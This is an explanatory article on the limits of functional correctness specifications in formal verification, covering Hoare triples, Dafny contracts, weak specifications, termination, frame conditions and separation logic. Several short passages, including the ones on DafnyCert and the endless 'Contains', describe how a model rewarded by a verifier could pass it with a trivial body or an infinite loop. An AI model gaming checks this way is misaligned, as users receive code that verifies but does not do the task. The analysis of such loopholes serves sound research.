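# What functional correctness specifications leave out: termination, resources, side effects and information flow

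## What a functional correctness specification says

Formal verification means proving, with an argument that a computer can check, that a program meets its specification, a written description of what it must do. The most basic kind is a functional correctness specification, which relates the values a program receives to the values it returns. For a sorting routine, it would require the output to be a rearrangement of the input in increasing order. *Behavioral Interface Specification Languages* (Hatcliff, Leavens and colleagues, 2009) surveys the notations for writing specifications and puts limits on time and memory in a separate category, with their own notations. A proof of functional correctness can therefore be sound and complete even if the program runs forever, erases memory it should have left alone, or reveals a password through the time it takes to answer.

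### Contracts and the Hoare triple

A functional specification usually has two parts. The precondition must hold when a caller starts the code, and the postcondition must hold when the code returns. Programmers call the pair a contract because it creates obligations for both the caller and the implementer. The caller must establish the precondition, and the implementer, who can assume it, must ensure the postcondition. The caller can rely on the postcondition only if the precondition held at the start.

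The logic behind this goes back to Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). Most authors now write his notation as {P} C {Q} and call it a Hoare triple. It means that if P holds before the command C starts, and C finishes, then Q holds afterwards. Hoare gave a rule for each kind of statement, so that a proof can follow the program text. The rule for assignment works backwards from the postcondition. For x ≥ 1 to hold after `x := x + 1`, the same claim must hold beforehand with x + 1 in place of x, which simplifies to x ≥ 0. The triples for two statements in sequence can be combined when the postcondition of the first is the precondition of the second. Loops are harder because nobody knows in advance how often the body will run, so the programmer supplies an invariant, a claim that holds before the loop and that every pass through the body preserves.

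A small search method shows all of this at work. `Contains(a, key)` must return true exactly when the integer `key` occurs in the array `a`. In the notation of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the contract and one correct implementation look like this:

```
method Contains(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (found: bool)
  ensures found <==> exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && a[j] == key
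{
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant i >= 0 && i <= a.Length
    invariant !exists j :: 0 <= j < i && a[j] == key
  {
    if a[i] == key { return true; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
  return false;
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition, and `<==>` means "exactly when". A precondition would go on a `requires` line, but there is none here. The Dafny reference manual gives the default as `requires true`, so callers may pass any array and any integer.

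### What a verifier checks, and what it rests on

A verifier is a program that checks a proof that code meets its specification. Dafny's works in stages, which Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025), in *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, describe. It first translates the method into Boogie, an intermediate language made for verification. From the Boogie text a generator produces verification conditions, which are logical formulas that together imply that the code meets its contract. An automatic prover such as Z3 then tries to prove each formula. For `Contains` the main ones come to this:

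1. Both invariants hold at the start. With i = 0, the loop has passed no elements yet, so the claim that none of them equals `key` is trivially true.
2. If the invariants hold and the loop runs once more, then either a[i] equals `key`, and returning true satisfies the postcondition, or it does not, and the invariants hold again for i + 1.
3. When the loop ends, i equals the length of the array, so no element equals `key`, and returning false satisfies the postcondition.

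The proof covers arrays of every length and does not involve running the method. A separate compiler then translates the method into C# or another ordinary programming language, leaving out the contract and invariants because they are used only in the proof. If Z3 fails to prove a formula, the code may be wrong, or it may be correct but the proof needs another hint from the programmer.

When other code calls `Contains`, the verifier checks the precondition at the call and then uses only the postcondition, not the body of `Contains`, to verify the calling code. This lets verification scale to large programs, but it also means that anything the contract omits is missing from every proof that relies on it.

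The trusted base of a proof is everything the proof relies on without proving it. For a Dafny program, it includes the translation to Boogie, the prover, the compiler, the runtime libraries and the hardware. Nezamabadi and colleagues report that neither Dafny's verifier nor its compiler has a correctness proof, and that earlier researchers found soundness bugs in both. A soundness bug in a verifier lets it accept a false claim. To address this, they wrote a new condition generator and a new compiler for a subset of Dafny with loops, method calls and arrays, and proved both correct in HOL4, a proof assistant. Their compiler's output goes to the CakeML compiler, which already had a correctness proof down to machine code.

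Such work reduces the trusted base but cannot eliminate it. The seL4 operating-system kernel has machine-checked proofs from its security properties down to its C code. In *What the Proofs Assume*, its developers say they still assume that the axioms of their logic are consistent and that their prover checked this particular proof correctly. They add that no proof gives absolute guarantees about the physical world. In a forum exchange about Lean, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language, Carneiro lists what a user of compiled Lean code must trust, including the compiler and any code that a programmer has told the compiler to substitute for the definition in the proof (Rute and Carneiro, 2023).

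### Strong and weak specifications

Even if all of that works perfectly, the proof is only as informative as the contract. If the postcondition of `Contains` required only that the array be non-empty whenever the answer is true, the one-line body `return false` would verify.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, give this defect an exact definition and a test. Write P(x) for the precondition on an input x, and Q(x, y) for the postcondition relating x to an output y. Let A(x) be the set of all outputs y that Q allows for x. Then:

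- A specification is strong if some input satisfies P and, for every input that does, A(x) has exactly one member.
- A specification is weak if A(x) has more than one member for at least one input that satisfies P.

If no input satisfies P, the specification is vacuous and any body will verify. If some permitted input has no allowed output, the specification is infeasible, because no body that returns on that input can meet it. The output y includes the returned values and the final contents of any memory the contract lets the method modify. The definition assumes that methods terminate and always give the same output for the same input.

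Silva and colleagues' tool, also called DafnyCert, produces a certificate either way, meaning a file that anyone can recheck with Dafny. To certify weakness it supplies a second implementation that verifies against the same contract, together with an input on which the two disagree. One of their cases is a method that computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. Its benchmark labels the contract strong. The postcondition, though, is only `result >= 0`. DafnyCert replaced the whole body with `result := 0`, and Dafny verified it. On a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original method returns 462 and the replacement returns 0. (A model whose score depends on the verifier's verdict could take the same shortcut.)

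To certify that a contract is strong, the tool writes a small test method that calls the original method twice on equal inputs and asserts that the outputs are equal. Dafny reasons about a call using only the contract, so it can prove the assertion only if the contract allows only one output for each input. Sometimes even a strong contract is not enough for the proof. One in the study fixes every element of a returned sequence, but Dafny could not prove that two such sequences were equal until the certificate compared them element by element.

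Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks for AI-written Dafny, Dafny-Synthesis and VeriEquivBench. They certified 587 of the contracts strong and 3,323 weak. DafnyCert found 3,570 of the certificates unaided, mostly by making small changes to a method, keeping the versions that still verified, and running them on generated inputs. A language-model agent produced another 336, and the researchers wrote the last four by hand. The same validator rechecks every certificate, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote it.

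That puts the weak share at 85%, but this figure is a poor guide to verified software in general. VeriEquivBench uses a language model to write one strong and one weak contract per problem, and the strong one does not have to pass verification. The study then dropped 2,612 methods that Dafny could not verify, and strong contracts were probably overrepresented among them.

The certificates disagree with the benchmarks' own labels for 638 methods, or 16.3%. Part of the disagreement arises because VeriEquivBench labels whole files, and a file labeled weak can contain a method with a strong contract. But even among its files with a single method, 252 of the 359 contracts labeled strong are weak. Human annotators were more accurate but also tended to label weak contracts strong. Of the 20 disagreements among the 218 Dafny-Synthesis methods, 19 are contracts that people had labeled strong but that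 admit more than one result.

A strong specification can still fail to match what the programmer wanted. The postcondition `ensures found == true` is strong because it allows only one answer, but it is the wrong contract for `Contains`. In the twentieth disagreement, the contract likewise allowed only one result, which did not match the task description, so the annotators' label of "weak" was fair by their own standard.

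A weak specification can still be adequate. Nezamabadi and colleagues illustrate their compiler with a method `Find`, which returns a position where `key` occurs, or a negative number if it occurs nowhere. If `key` occurs twice, the method may return either position, and if `key` is absent, it may return any negative number. That contract is weak by the definition, but it would suit most callers. A weak specification causes problems when someone depends on behavior it leaves open. Silva and colleagues give the example of IronFleet, a distributed system with a Dafny proof, whose specification did not require it to execute each request exactly once, although the implementation did. When Fonseca and colleagues studied the system in 2017, they disabled the code that filters out duplicate requests, and the modified version still verified.

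### Silent specifications

The contract for `Contains` does not have this gap. By default, Dafny forbids a method from writing to an array unless its contract lists that array, so `a` has the same contents before and after the call. The postcondition requires `found` to be true exactly when `key` occurs in `a`. A(x) therefore has exactly one member for every input, and the contract is strong. DafnyCert's double call would confirm this, because both calls must return the same answer.

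The contract still leaves out nearly everything else a caller might care about. Q(x, y) refers only to the input and the output, and has no symbol for the number of steps taken, the memory used during execution, another thread, or an observer timing the execution. Two bodies that return the same answers satisfy exactly the same contracts of this form, however much they differ in other ways.

A specifier can fix a weak specification by writing a better postcondition in the same vocabulary. A silent specification omits a property that no postcondition in that vocabulary can express, because the property is not a relation between one input and one output. To state it, the specifier has to extend the vocabulary with, for example, a count of steps, a list of memory that must stay unchanged, or a second run to compare with the first. A certificate of strength does not detect this omission, because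 it compares only outputs.

Whether a contract constrains a property too weakly or doesn't cover it at all depends on what counts as output. Silva and colleagues treat the memory that a method may modify as output, so a contract that leaves this memory unconstrained is weak by their definition. If they also treated the number of steps as output, the contract for `Contains` would be weak too, because it allows any number.

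AI-written programs can satisfy contracts of this kind and still run out of time or memory. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) had language models write Dafny programs for competition problems against fixed contracts, and ran the verified programs on the competition's own tests under time limits. Of 75 verified programs for easy problems, 32 passed, 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory. Of 52 for medium problems, 6 passed, 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. None failed by giving a wrong answer. Dafny's translation to Python, which handles sets and maps slowly, is partly responsible, and the totals do not separate its effect from that of bad algorithms. But Breen and colleagues note that their contracts generally left running time and memory unconstrained, so a model could choose whatever was easiest to verify.

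Hoare's 1969 paper states that its rules give no basis for proving that a program finishes. A program might not finish, it explains, because of an infinite loop, a number out of range, full storage or an operating system's time limit. The rules also assume that evaluating an expression has no side effects, and the paper states that it does not cover input and output or parallel execution.

Individual verifiers fill some of these silences by default. Dafny, for one, demands a proof of termination unless the programmer writes `decreases *`. Taken as a bare promise about the returned value, the contract for `Contains` is compatible with code that:

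- loops forever whenever the key is absent, and so never returns a wrong answer;
- fills some other array, which the caller still needs, with zeros;
- keeps its index in a 32-bit machine integer that overflows on a long enough array, although the proof treated the index as unbounded;
- searches the whole array again for every element in it, which on a million elements costs a trillion comparisons;
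- writes the key to a log file, or crashes because the stack is full;
- reads the array while another thread is changing it, and returns an answer that was true at no single moment;
- leaves a copy of a secret key where a less privileged user can read it;
- stops at the first match, as the implementation above does, so that its running time reveals roughly where the key sits;
- takes equally long for every key as written, until a compiler optimizes it or a processor executes part of it speculatively.

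## Termination: partial and total correctness

A version of `Contains` that loops forever when the key is absent can meet its contract under partial correctness, but not under total correctness. Partial correctness requires the result to satisfy the postcondition if the program returns. Total correctness also requires the program to return. Hoare's triple {P} C {Q} expresses partial correctness. Lecture notes from the University of Nottingham use [P] C [Q] for total correctness.

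### Two rules for a loop

In a simple language without recursion, only loops can run forever, so only the rule for loops has to change. Let I be the invariant, B the condition that keeps the loop going, and S the loop's body. Hoare's rule and its total counterpart are:

```
partial:  if    {I ∧ B} S {I}
          then  {I} while B do S {I ∧ ¬B}

total:    if    [I ∧ B ∧ V = v] S [I ∧ V < v]
          and   I ∧ B implies V ≥ 0
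          then  [I] while B do S [I ∧ ¬B]
```

The total rule adds an integer expression V, called the termination measure or variant, and writes v for its value at the start of a pass. Every pass must lower V, and V cannot be negative while the loop is still going, so the number of passes is finite. The same reasoning works for non-integer values if their order is well-founded, meaning it has no infinite descending sequence. The positive fractions are not well-founded, because one can halve a fraction forever.

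Before Hoare's paper, Floyd had already aimed at proofs of termination as well as correctness in *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967). Manna and Pnueli extended Hoare's method in *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs* (1975) so that a single proof could establish both.

### The program that meets every contract

Without the measure, one program satisfies every contract. It is `while true do skip`, where `skip` does nothing. To prove it under the partial rule, take "true" as the invariant. It holds at the start, and `skip` preserves it. The rule then gives the postcondition "true and not true", which is false, and a false statement implies anything, including the postcondition of `Contains`. In Dafny, the whole implementation is:

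```
method Contains(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (found: bool)
  ensures found <==> exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && a[j] == key
  decreases *
{
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
}
```

The contract is strong, but it only limits what the method may return, and this method never returns. The proof fails under the total-correctness rule because the loop body, `skip`, leaves every expression unchanged and so cannot lower any measure.

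In 2008 Pariente encountered this behavior in Jessie, a plug-in for the C verifier Frama-C. Jessie accepted the postcondition that `*p` equals 4 for a function that set `*p` to 3 in an endless loop. Moy replied in *Partial correctness explained to children!* (2008) that no run reaches the state the postcondition describes, so every proposition is true there. By default, Jessie did not require loops to terminate. Pariente had also asked whether anything would warn users who forgot to check termination that they could prove any postcondition.

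Programmers can also fall into this by accident. A textbook from Kansas State University has a multiplication routine that counts up from 0 until it reaches n. The verifier Logika accepts it, although it loops forever when n is −1. Hoare's own worked example has a similar gap. It divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with all variables nonnegative:

```
r := x; q := 0;
while y <= r do (r := r - y; q := 1 + q)
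```

Hoare proves without any precondition that when his division program finishes, x = r + y × q and r < y. If y is 0, each pass subtracts nothing and the loop never ends. No program that returns could meet the contract when y is 0, since no nonnegative remainder is less than 0. Hoare notes that the theorem is necessary but not sufficient for the program's correctness. Trying to prove total correctness reveals the missing precondition, y > 0, because the natural measure, r, decreases on each pass only if y is positive.

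### Finding a measure

For the original `Contains`, the measure is `a.Length - i`, the number of elements the loop has not yet examined. Each pass either returns or adds 1 to `i`, and the measure stays positive while `i < a.Length`. Dafny infers this measure from the loop condition, so the code did not need to state it.

Some loops need a termination measure with more than one number. *Specifications, Programs, and Total Correctness* (Hehner, 1999) gives an example with two natural numbers, x and y. While they are not both 0, the loop subtracts 1 from y if y is positive. Otherwise it subtracts 1 from x and sets y to an arbitrary natural number. Since y can jump to any size, neither y nor x + y falls on every pass. The pair (x, y) does, if pairs are compared by x first and by y only to break ties. This order is well-founded because x can fall only finitely often, and between two falls of x,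 y can also fall only finitely often. Dafny accepts such tuples as termination measures.

For other loops, nobody has found a measure. The Collatz iteration starts from a positive integer n, halves it if it is even, replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, and stops at 1. From 7 it climbs to 52 and reaches 1 after 16 steps. The partial-correctness triple {n ≥ 1} loop {n = 1} is trivial to prove, because the loop stops only when n is 1. The total-correctness triple [n ≥ 1] loop [n = 1] is the Collatz conjecture, which dates from the 1930s. The Dafny tutorial includes this loop and marks it `decreases *`.

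If the conjecture is true, the number of steps left before reaching 1 is a measure. But to use it, we would first have to prove that this number is finite for every n, which is the conjecture itself. The difficulty is finding a measure that can be shown to be one without first proving the conjecture.

Yolcu, Aaronson and Heule (2021), in *An Automated Approach to the Collatz Conjecture*, used a computer to search for a proof that the Collatz iteration terminates. They encoded the iteration as a small set of rules for rewriting strings of digits, and proved that the rewriting always stops if and only if the conjecture is true. They then used a solver to look for functions on vectors of natural numbers, one for each symbol, such that every rewrite lowers the result. This produced proofs of several weakened versions of the conjecture but not of the conjecture itself.

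*Divergent Trajectories in the 3x+1 Problem and a S-Units Equation* (Verger-Gaugry, November 2026) still described it as unknown whether any starting value leads to a sequence that grows without limit. Yolcu and colleagues report that computers had checked every starting value up to 2^68 by 2020. There is also a proof, checked in Lean and published on ProofAtlas, a site for AI-assisted mathematics, that a positive fraction of starting values n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps, but a total correctness proof must cover every starting value.

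### What undecidability rules out

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the run will halt. An automatic termination checker that never gives a wrong answer must therefore fail to give an answer in some cases. Hehner adds, citing Gödel and Turing, that any consistent theory of total correctness is incomplete about termination. In any such theory, some programs halt on every input but cannot be proved to do so.

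Undecidability does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program terminates. Ferreira mentions it in *Software Specification* and goes straight on to measures. The programmer can supply the measure, and the verifier then only has to check that it decreases.

A particular loop can be proved to terminate even when termination is undecidable for the class of loops it belongs to. Conway proved in 1972 that a generalization of the Collatz problem is undecidable, and Yolcu and colleagues think such results help explain why the original is so hard. However, *Up or down at every integer* (Vasilyev, 2026) proves convergence for slightly altered versions of the Collatz iteration. Vasilyev's form of the iteration sends an odd n up to (3n + 1)/2. If odd numbers that leave a remainder of 9 or 15 on division by 16 instead go down to (n + 1)/2, every starting value reaches the cycle 1, 2. This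 changes the rule for an eighth of all integers, and another version changes it for only 4.3%. These maps belong to a class about which questions are undecidable in general, so the undecidability of the class is no evidence that the Collatz conjecture has no proof.

### Loops, circular lemmas and servers

The effect of nontermination on a proof depends on where it occurs. If compiled code loops forever, the verifier may accept false statements about what comes after the loop, but execution never reaches that point, so the user gets no answer rather than a wrong one. The online book for Gobra, a verifier for Go, shows an arbitrary assertion passing after a call that never returns.

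A circular lemma is much more dangerous. A lemma in Dafny is a proof in the form of a method, and the compiler erases it. Suppose Dafny allowed this one:

```
lemma Anything()
  ensures false
{
  Anything();
}
```

Under the usual treatment of calls, the verifier would assume the postcondition of the inner call, which is false, and so accept the lemma. It would then accept any method that calls `Anything`, whatever the method's contract. Because the lemma never runs, no endless loop would stop the method from returning a wrong answer.

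Rubin (2009), in *The rap against "while True:" loops*, says that termination proofs in verification systems serve to keep the logic consistent and generally have little to do with whether a program finishes in a reasonable time. Dafny therefore lets programmers waive termination proofs for loops and compiled methods but not for functions or lemmas, according to the *Specifications* chapter of its reference manual. Gobra checks only partial correctness by default, but it also requires termination measures for pure functions and for ghost functions, which exist only for the proof.

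AdaCore's *SPARK 2014 Rationale* (2013) gives the example of a function, usable in contracts, in which `Is_Valid(X)` returns `not Is_Valid(X)`. Treated as an axiom, this definition makes a truth value equal to its own negation, and a prover that finds the contradiction can prove anything. GNATprove, the verifier for the SPARK language, did not check termination at the time, so the definition could have invalidated the proof of any code that used it, directly or indirectly. A function containing an ordinary endless loop did not cause this problem, because GNATprove turned only functions defined by a single expression into axioms.

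A server should run forever. A proof that its main loop terminates would reveal a bug, and a postcondition for that loop would be pointless, since a loop that never exits satisfies every postcondition under partial correctness. One can still require total correctness of the code that handles each request. But clients need every request to eventually get a reply, and that is a property of the whole run.

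To state such promises, computer scientists use traces. A trace is the sequence of states or events in one run, and they distinguish two kinds of property that a trace can have:

- A safety property rules out something bad. If a trace violates it, the violation has happened by some definite point, and nothing later can undo it.
- A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. No finite part of a run can violate it. In the definition on the lecture slides *Defining Liveness*, every partial run has some continuation that satisfies the property.

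Partial correctness is a safety property, the bad event being the return of a wrong answer. Termination is a liveness property, and total correctness is the combination. In fact every property of single traces is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Proofs of safety rest on invariants, and proofs of liveness on well-founded measures. For a server that takes requests in order of arrival, the measure for a given request can be the number of requests ahead of it, which falls whenever the server finishes one. (With several threads, deadlock and starvation make such proofs harder.)

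Hillel Wayne points out in his newsletter Computer Things that a system satisfies all safety properties if it does nothing. A server specified only by what it must never do can therefore be as useless as the version of `Contains` that never terminates.

### Is termination without a time bound worth proving?

Hehner calls total correctness a mistake because it requires termination without a time bound, which he considers "a worthless promise". If a specification promises that x will equal 2 in under 100 seconds, the customer can complain if the value is different or the run reaches 100 seconds. If it promises only that the program will finish, there is never a time when the customer can complain. His *Observations on the Halting Problem* (2016) imagines a vendor who offers a million times the purchase price if any execution fails to terminate. This offer carries no risk for the vendor, who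 can answer every complaint with "wait longer".

Hehner prefers to add a time variable t, increase it by 1 on each pass, and reason about it under partial correctness like any other variable. One of his examples halves x, rounding down, until x equals 1. For x ≥ 1 he bounds the number of passes by the logarithm of x, and for x < 1 he shows in the same notation that the loop never ends. The usual termination proof would use x as the measure, which amounts to proving that the loop makes at most x passes and then discarding that bound. Hehner therefore calls the measure "time in disguise".

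This is a good argument for keeping the bound when finding it takes no extra work. It is a weaker argument against termination proofs, because it considers only what a customer can learn by running the program. A customer with a checked proof knows that the program terminates without running it. No finite run can refute termination simply because termination is a liveness property. According to an encyclopedia article on WordDisk, proving that some bound exists is also likely to be easier than proving a specific one, which takes detailed accounting. Hehner's loop with the arbitrary values of y supports this. He finds a time bound for it, but the formula contains an unknown function standing for the values y will receive, so the customer cannot get a deadline from it.

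How a specification states termination does matter. The University of Toronto's *termination*, a worked exercise for Hehner's textbook, considers the requirement that a program started at a finite time must end at a finite time. An infinite loop meets this requirement under Hehner's rules, because the loop adds 1 to the time variable t and starts again, and if the rest of the run ends at a finite time, so does the whole. A numerical bound prevents this circular reasoning: if the rest takes at most 5 steps, the whole takes at most 6, which does not establish a limit of 5. A termination measure also prevents it, because the measure must decrease on every pass.

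The endless `Contains` is the strongest reason to require termination. If a verifier checks only partial correctness, a model rewarded for getting code accepted can submit the same infinite loop for every problem. Requiring termination rules that out, even without a time limit. In *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 translated ten Python programs for the Why3 verifier. The model could not prove that its recursive factorial function terminated, and switched to a simpler loop. A model could still write a program that counts to 10^100 before it returns, but the delay would not help it pass the verifier, because its result would still have to satisfy the postcondition. For the user, the wait would be as bad as an infinite loop, and only a bound on running time would exclude such a program.

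## Frame conditions: stating what must not change

A method can return the right answer quickly and still damage its caller's data. Suppose `Contains` sorts the array and then uses binary search, which needs only about 20 comparisons to search a million elements. The answer is correct because sorting neither adds nor removes elements, but the caller's array is now in a different order. If `a[i]` was the exam score of student i, a caller who only asked whether anyone had scored 100 now has scores matched to the wrong students.

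Nothing in a promise about `found` rules this out. That takes a frame condition, a statement of what the code must leave unchanged.

### The frame problem

Verifiers need frame conditions even when a method changes nothing its caller relies on. *Specification and Verification*, a retrospective by the developers of Microsoft's Spec# language, explains that their verifier handles each call by giving an arbitrary value to everything the method might modify, then assuming the postcondition. Without a frame condition to limit what the method might modify, this step erases everything the caller had established. If a caller set a field `total` to 5 and then called `Contains`, the verifier could no longer prove that `total` is 5.

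Researchers in artificial intelligence had met the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes it as the challenge of representing an action's effects in logic without listing many obvious non-effects. *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) applied the name to procedures.

The obvious remedy is to list the non-effects in the postcondition anyway. There, `old(e)` means the value that `e` had when the call began, so `ensures total == old(total)` requires the call to leave `total` unchanged. The tutorial for OpenJML, a verifier for Java, tries this on a method that increments one of two counters, and the method verifies. But the tutorial rejects the technique for general use, because no contract can list every variable visible to a caller, and some of those variables are not visible to the method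 itself. Engel, Roth and colleagues, in *Verification of Modifies Clauses in Dynamic Logic with Non-rigid Functions*, call the approach cumbersome, and impossible when the surrounding program is not entirely known. Library authors are normally in that situation, because they write the contracts before most of the callers exist.

Pointers make frame conditions longer still, because two structures may share memory. Reynolds, in *Separation Logic* (2002), gives the example of a loop that reverses a linked list in place. The loop will malfunction if the reversed part and the remaining part share any nodes, so its invariant must state that they don't. If the loop should leave another list unchanged, the invariant must also state that this list shares no nodes with either part. Keeping n lists separate takes n(n − 1)/2 such conditions, one for each pair.

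### Modifies clauses and what they permit

Most contract languages turn the list around. The contract names what the method may change, and everything else must stay as it was. Dafny's keyword for this is `modifies`. The original contract for `Contains` has no such clause, so Dafny rejects the sorting version. A programmer who wants it to verify has to add one:

```
method Contains(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (found: bool)
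  modifies a
  ensures found <==> exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && a[j] == key
```

The clause protects every other existing array, but it grants permission to do anything at all to `a`. And `a[j]` in a postcondition refers to the contents when the method returns, so this body meets the contract too:

```
{
  if a.Length == 0 { return false; }
  a[0] := key;
  assert a[0] == key;   // a hint for the prover
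  return true;
}
```

It plants the key in the array and then reports having found it. Writing `old(a[j])` instead of `a[j]` fixes the answer, which must now be about the array that the caller passed in. But a body could still search that array correctly and fill it with zeros before returning. To prevent this, the contract needs a postcondition about the final contents of `a`, for example one of these:

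```
ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))   // same elements, any order
ensures a[..] == old(a[..])                       // same elements, same order
```

A multiset records how many times each element occurs and ignores the order. The multiset version excludes the zeros but still allows sorting, so only the other version would protect the exam scores.

Silva and colleagues count modifiable memory as output, so adding only `modifies a` to the strong contract for `Contains` makes it weak.

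A body might also sort the array, search it, and then restore the original order. Whether this needs permission depends on the tool. OpenJML defines its clause, `assignable`, by the locations a method might assign during its execution, so the clause must cover the temporary sort. A rule that only compared the array before and after the call would allow the sort without permission, though another thread could still see the array while it was sorted.

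Aliasing, where two names refer to the same object, limits what a caller can conclude from a modifies clause. Suppose the caller also has an array `b` and wants to know that the call does not change its contents. The clause `modifies a` guarantees this only if `a` and `b` are different arrays, so the caller must first prove `b != a`.

The simplest way to keep the binary search is to copy the array and sort the copy. The method then needs no modifies clause, even though it writes to the copy. Microsoft Research's *Dafny Quick Reference* defines a method's frame as the objects its contract lists plus the objects its body allocates. Writing to the copy is safe because no caller can have relied on the contents of an array that did not exist before the call.

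To apply that exemption, the verifier has to track which objects are new. Slides presented to IFIP WG 2.3, a working group on programming methodology, describe two ways to encode this, one with a field in each object that records whether it is allocated and the other with an allocation time. Contracts also have to state what is new. In an example from the Dafny FAQ, a `Main` method creates an object and then calls a method that writes to an array inside it. Dafny reports an error because `Main` has no permission to modify the array. The object is provably new, but its constructor might have stored an older array in it. The constructor's contract has to rule this out with `ensures fresh(intarray)`.

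### Hidden state and dynamic frames

A modifies clause has to name what may change, which is awkward when the data is private. For example, a class may store a collection of integers in a private array and show its clients only a mathematical set, `Elements`. Kassios (2006), in *Dynamic Frames*, shows why it is unsound, in a language with pointers, to read `modifies Elements` as permission to change `Elements` and everything it depends on. Another module may define a value y as the first element of an array, and its pointer may lead to the collection's private array. Inserting an element at the front then changes y, although nothing in either module's public specification connects y to `Elements`. This is called abstract aliasing.

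Earlier solutions restricted what programs could do with pointers, so that abstract aliasing could not arise. Kassios instead made it possible to state in a specification that two values are independent. A dynamic frame is a set of memory locations that a specification can refer to like any other variable. Let a prime mark the value of something after a computation, and let Used be the set of locations allocated before it. For a dynamic frame f, Kassios defines:

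- Ξf: every location in f holds the same value before and after.
- Δf: Ξ(Used \ f), so the computation changes nothing outside f, except that it may allocate new memory.
- f frames v: any computation that satisfies Ξf leaves v unchanged. In other words, v depends only on locations in f.

Suppose that f frames x, g frames y, and f and g have no location in common. Then any computation that satisfies Δf leaves y unchanged, because Δf preserves every allocated location outside f, which includes all of g, and y depends only on g.

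The frames are called dynamic because they can change as the program runs. When a collection outgrows its array, it needs a new array, which f must then include. To keep f and g disjoint, Kassios also requires that f′ ⊆ f ∪ Unused, where Unused is the set of locations not yet allocated. This lets f grow only into unallocated memory, which cannot already belong to g.

Dafny adopted the idea. By convention, a class has a field `Repr`, used only in proofs, that holds the set of objects making up its representation, and a predicate `Valid()` that states its invariant. Ferreira credits dynamic frames with letting Dafny scale to larger programs. As a method of the collection class, `Contains` could have this contract:

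```
method Contains(key: int) returns (found: bool)
  requires Valid()
  modifies Repr
  ensures Valid() && fresh(Repr - old(Repr))
  ensures Elements == old(Elements)
  ensures found <==> key in Elements
```

The `fresh` condition is Kassios's requirement that the frame grow only by adding newly allocated memory. Under this contract, the method may sort the private array, which is harmless here because a set has no order. It may also cache the last key and answer, provided the cache is in `Repr`.

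Any method that calls this `Contains` on an existing collection must itself have permission to modify `Repr`, and so must its callers, even though none of them can observe a difference. `Contains` also can't be used in other contracts, which may call only code without side effects. Spec# relaxes that restriction slightly. According to *Specification and Verification*, a method used in a contract may update objects that it creates itself, such as an iterator over a list, but may not change any object that existed before. A caching `Contains` would still fail the check because its cache persists from one call to the next.

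### Separation logic and the frame rule

Separation logic, which Reynolds, O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, builds disjointness into the language of assertions. The assertion x ↦ v describes memory consisting of exactly one cell, at address x, containing v. The separating conjunction P * Q holds if the memory can be split into two parts with no address in common, one satisfying P and the other satisfying Q. So x ↦ 1 * y ↦ 2 can be true only if x and y differ, and x ↦ 1 * x ↦ 1 is always false.

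Ordinary Hoare logic lets a proof add a fact R to both the precondition and the postcondition of a command, as long as the command assigns to no variable in R. Reynolds shows how this fails with pointers. The command `[x] := 4` stores 4 at address x. Adding "and y ↦ 3" to both sides gives a false claim when x and y are the same address, since the cell cannot hold 4 and 3 at once. O'Hearn's frame rule restores the principle by using the separating conjunction:

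```
if    {P} C {Q}
then  {P * R} C {Q * R}
      provided C assigns to no variable that occurs in R
```

The rule is sound because a triple in separation logic also guarantees that the command never accesses an address outside the memory it has. Suppose C starts in a memory where P holds for one part and R for the rest. If C accessed a cell in R's part, it would crash when started with P's part alone, which the triple {P} C {Q} rules out. R's part therefore stays unchanged.

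As an example of the rule, a sort uses two writes to order an array at address a that holds 9 and 5. The caller also has a cell b containing 7.

```
1.  {a ↦ 9}            [a] := 5      {a ↦ 5}              write
2.  {a ↦ 9 * a+1 ↦ 5}  [a] := 5      {a ↦ 5 * a+1 ↦ 5}    frame, R is a+1 ↦ 5
3.  {a+1 ↦ 5}          [a+1] := 9    {a+1 ↦ 9}            write
4.  {a ↦ 5 * a+1 ↦ 5}  [a+1] := 9    {a ↦ 5 * a+1 ↦ 9}    frame, R is a ↦ 5
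5.  {a ↦ 9 * a+1 ↦ 5}  both writes   {a ↦ 5 * a+1 ↦ 9}    2 then 4
6.  {a ↦ 9 * a+1 ↦ 5 * b ↦ 7}  both writes
    {a ↦ 5 * a+1 ↦ 9 * b ↦ 7}                             frame, R is b ↦ 7
```

The first five lines prove the sort correct without mentioning b, and the caller adds b in the last line without redoing the proof. Recursive code benefits in the same way. In a later review article, also called *Separation Logic* (2019), O'Hearn verifies a C function that deletes a binary tree by deleting the left subtree, then the right, then the root. Its specification mentions only the tree it receives. It doesn't have to state that deleting the left subtree leaves the right one intact, because that follows from the frame rule.

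Separation logic has a problem similar to that of `modifies a`, because code may change any memory its precondition describes. Reynolds discusses a procedure that copies a tree whose parts may share memory. A natural contract requires that afterwards the input still represents the same tree and the output is a separate copy. Suppose one pointer leads to the tree ((3·4)·(5·6)) and another leads to its right half, (5·6). The contract would allow the procedure to swap both the contents of the two halves and the links to them. Followed from the root, the tree would be the same as before, but the other pointer would now lead to (3·4). The real procedure does not do this, but the contract is too weak to prove that by induction, because the proof must also rely on it for the recursive calls. Reynolds strengthens the contract with a variable p that stands for any assertion, and requires that if p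 held of the memory before the call, it still holds afterwards. For `Contains`, the corresponding repair is `a[..] == old(a[..])`.

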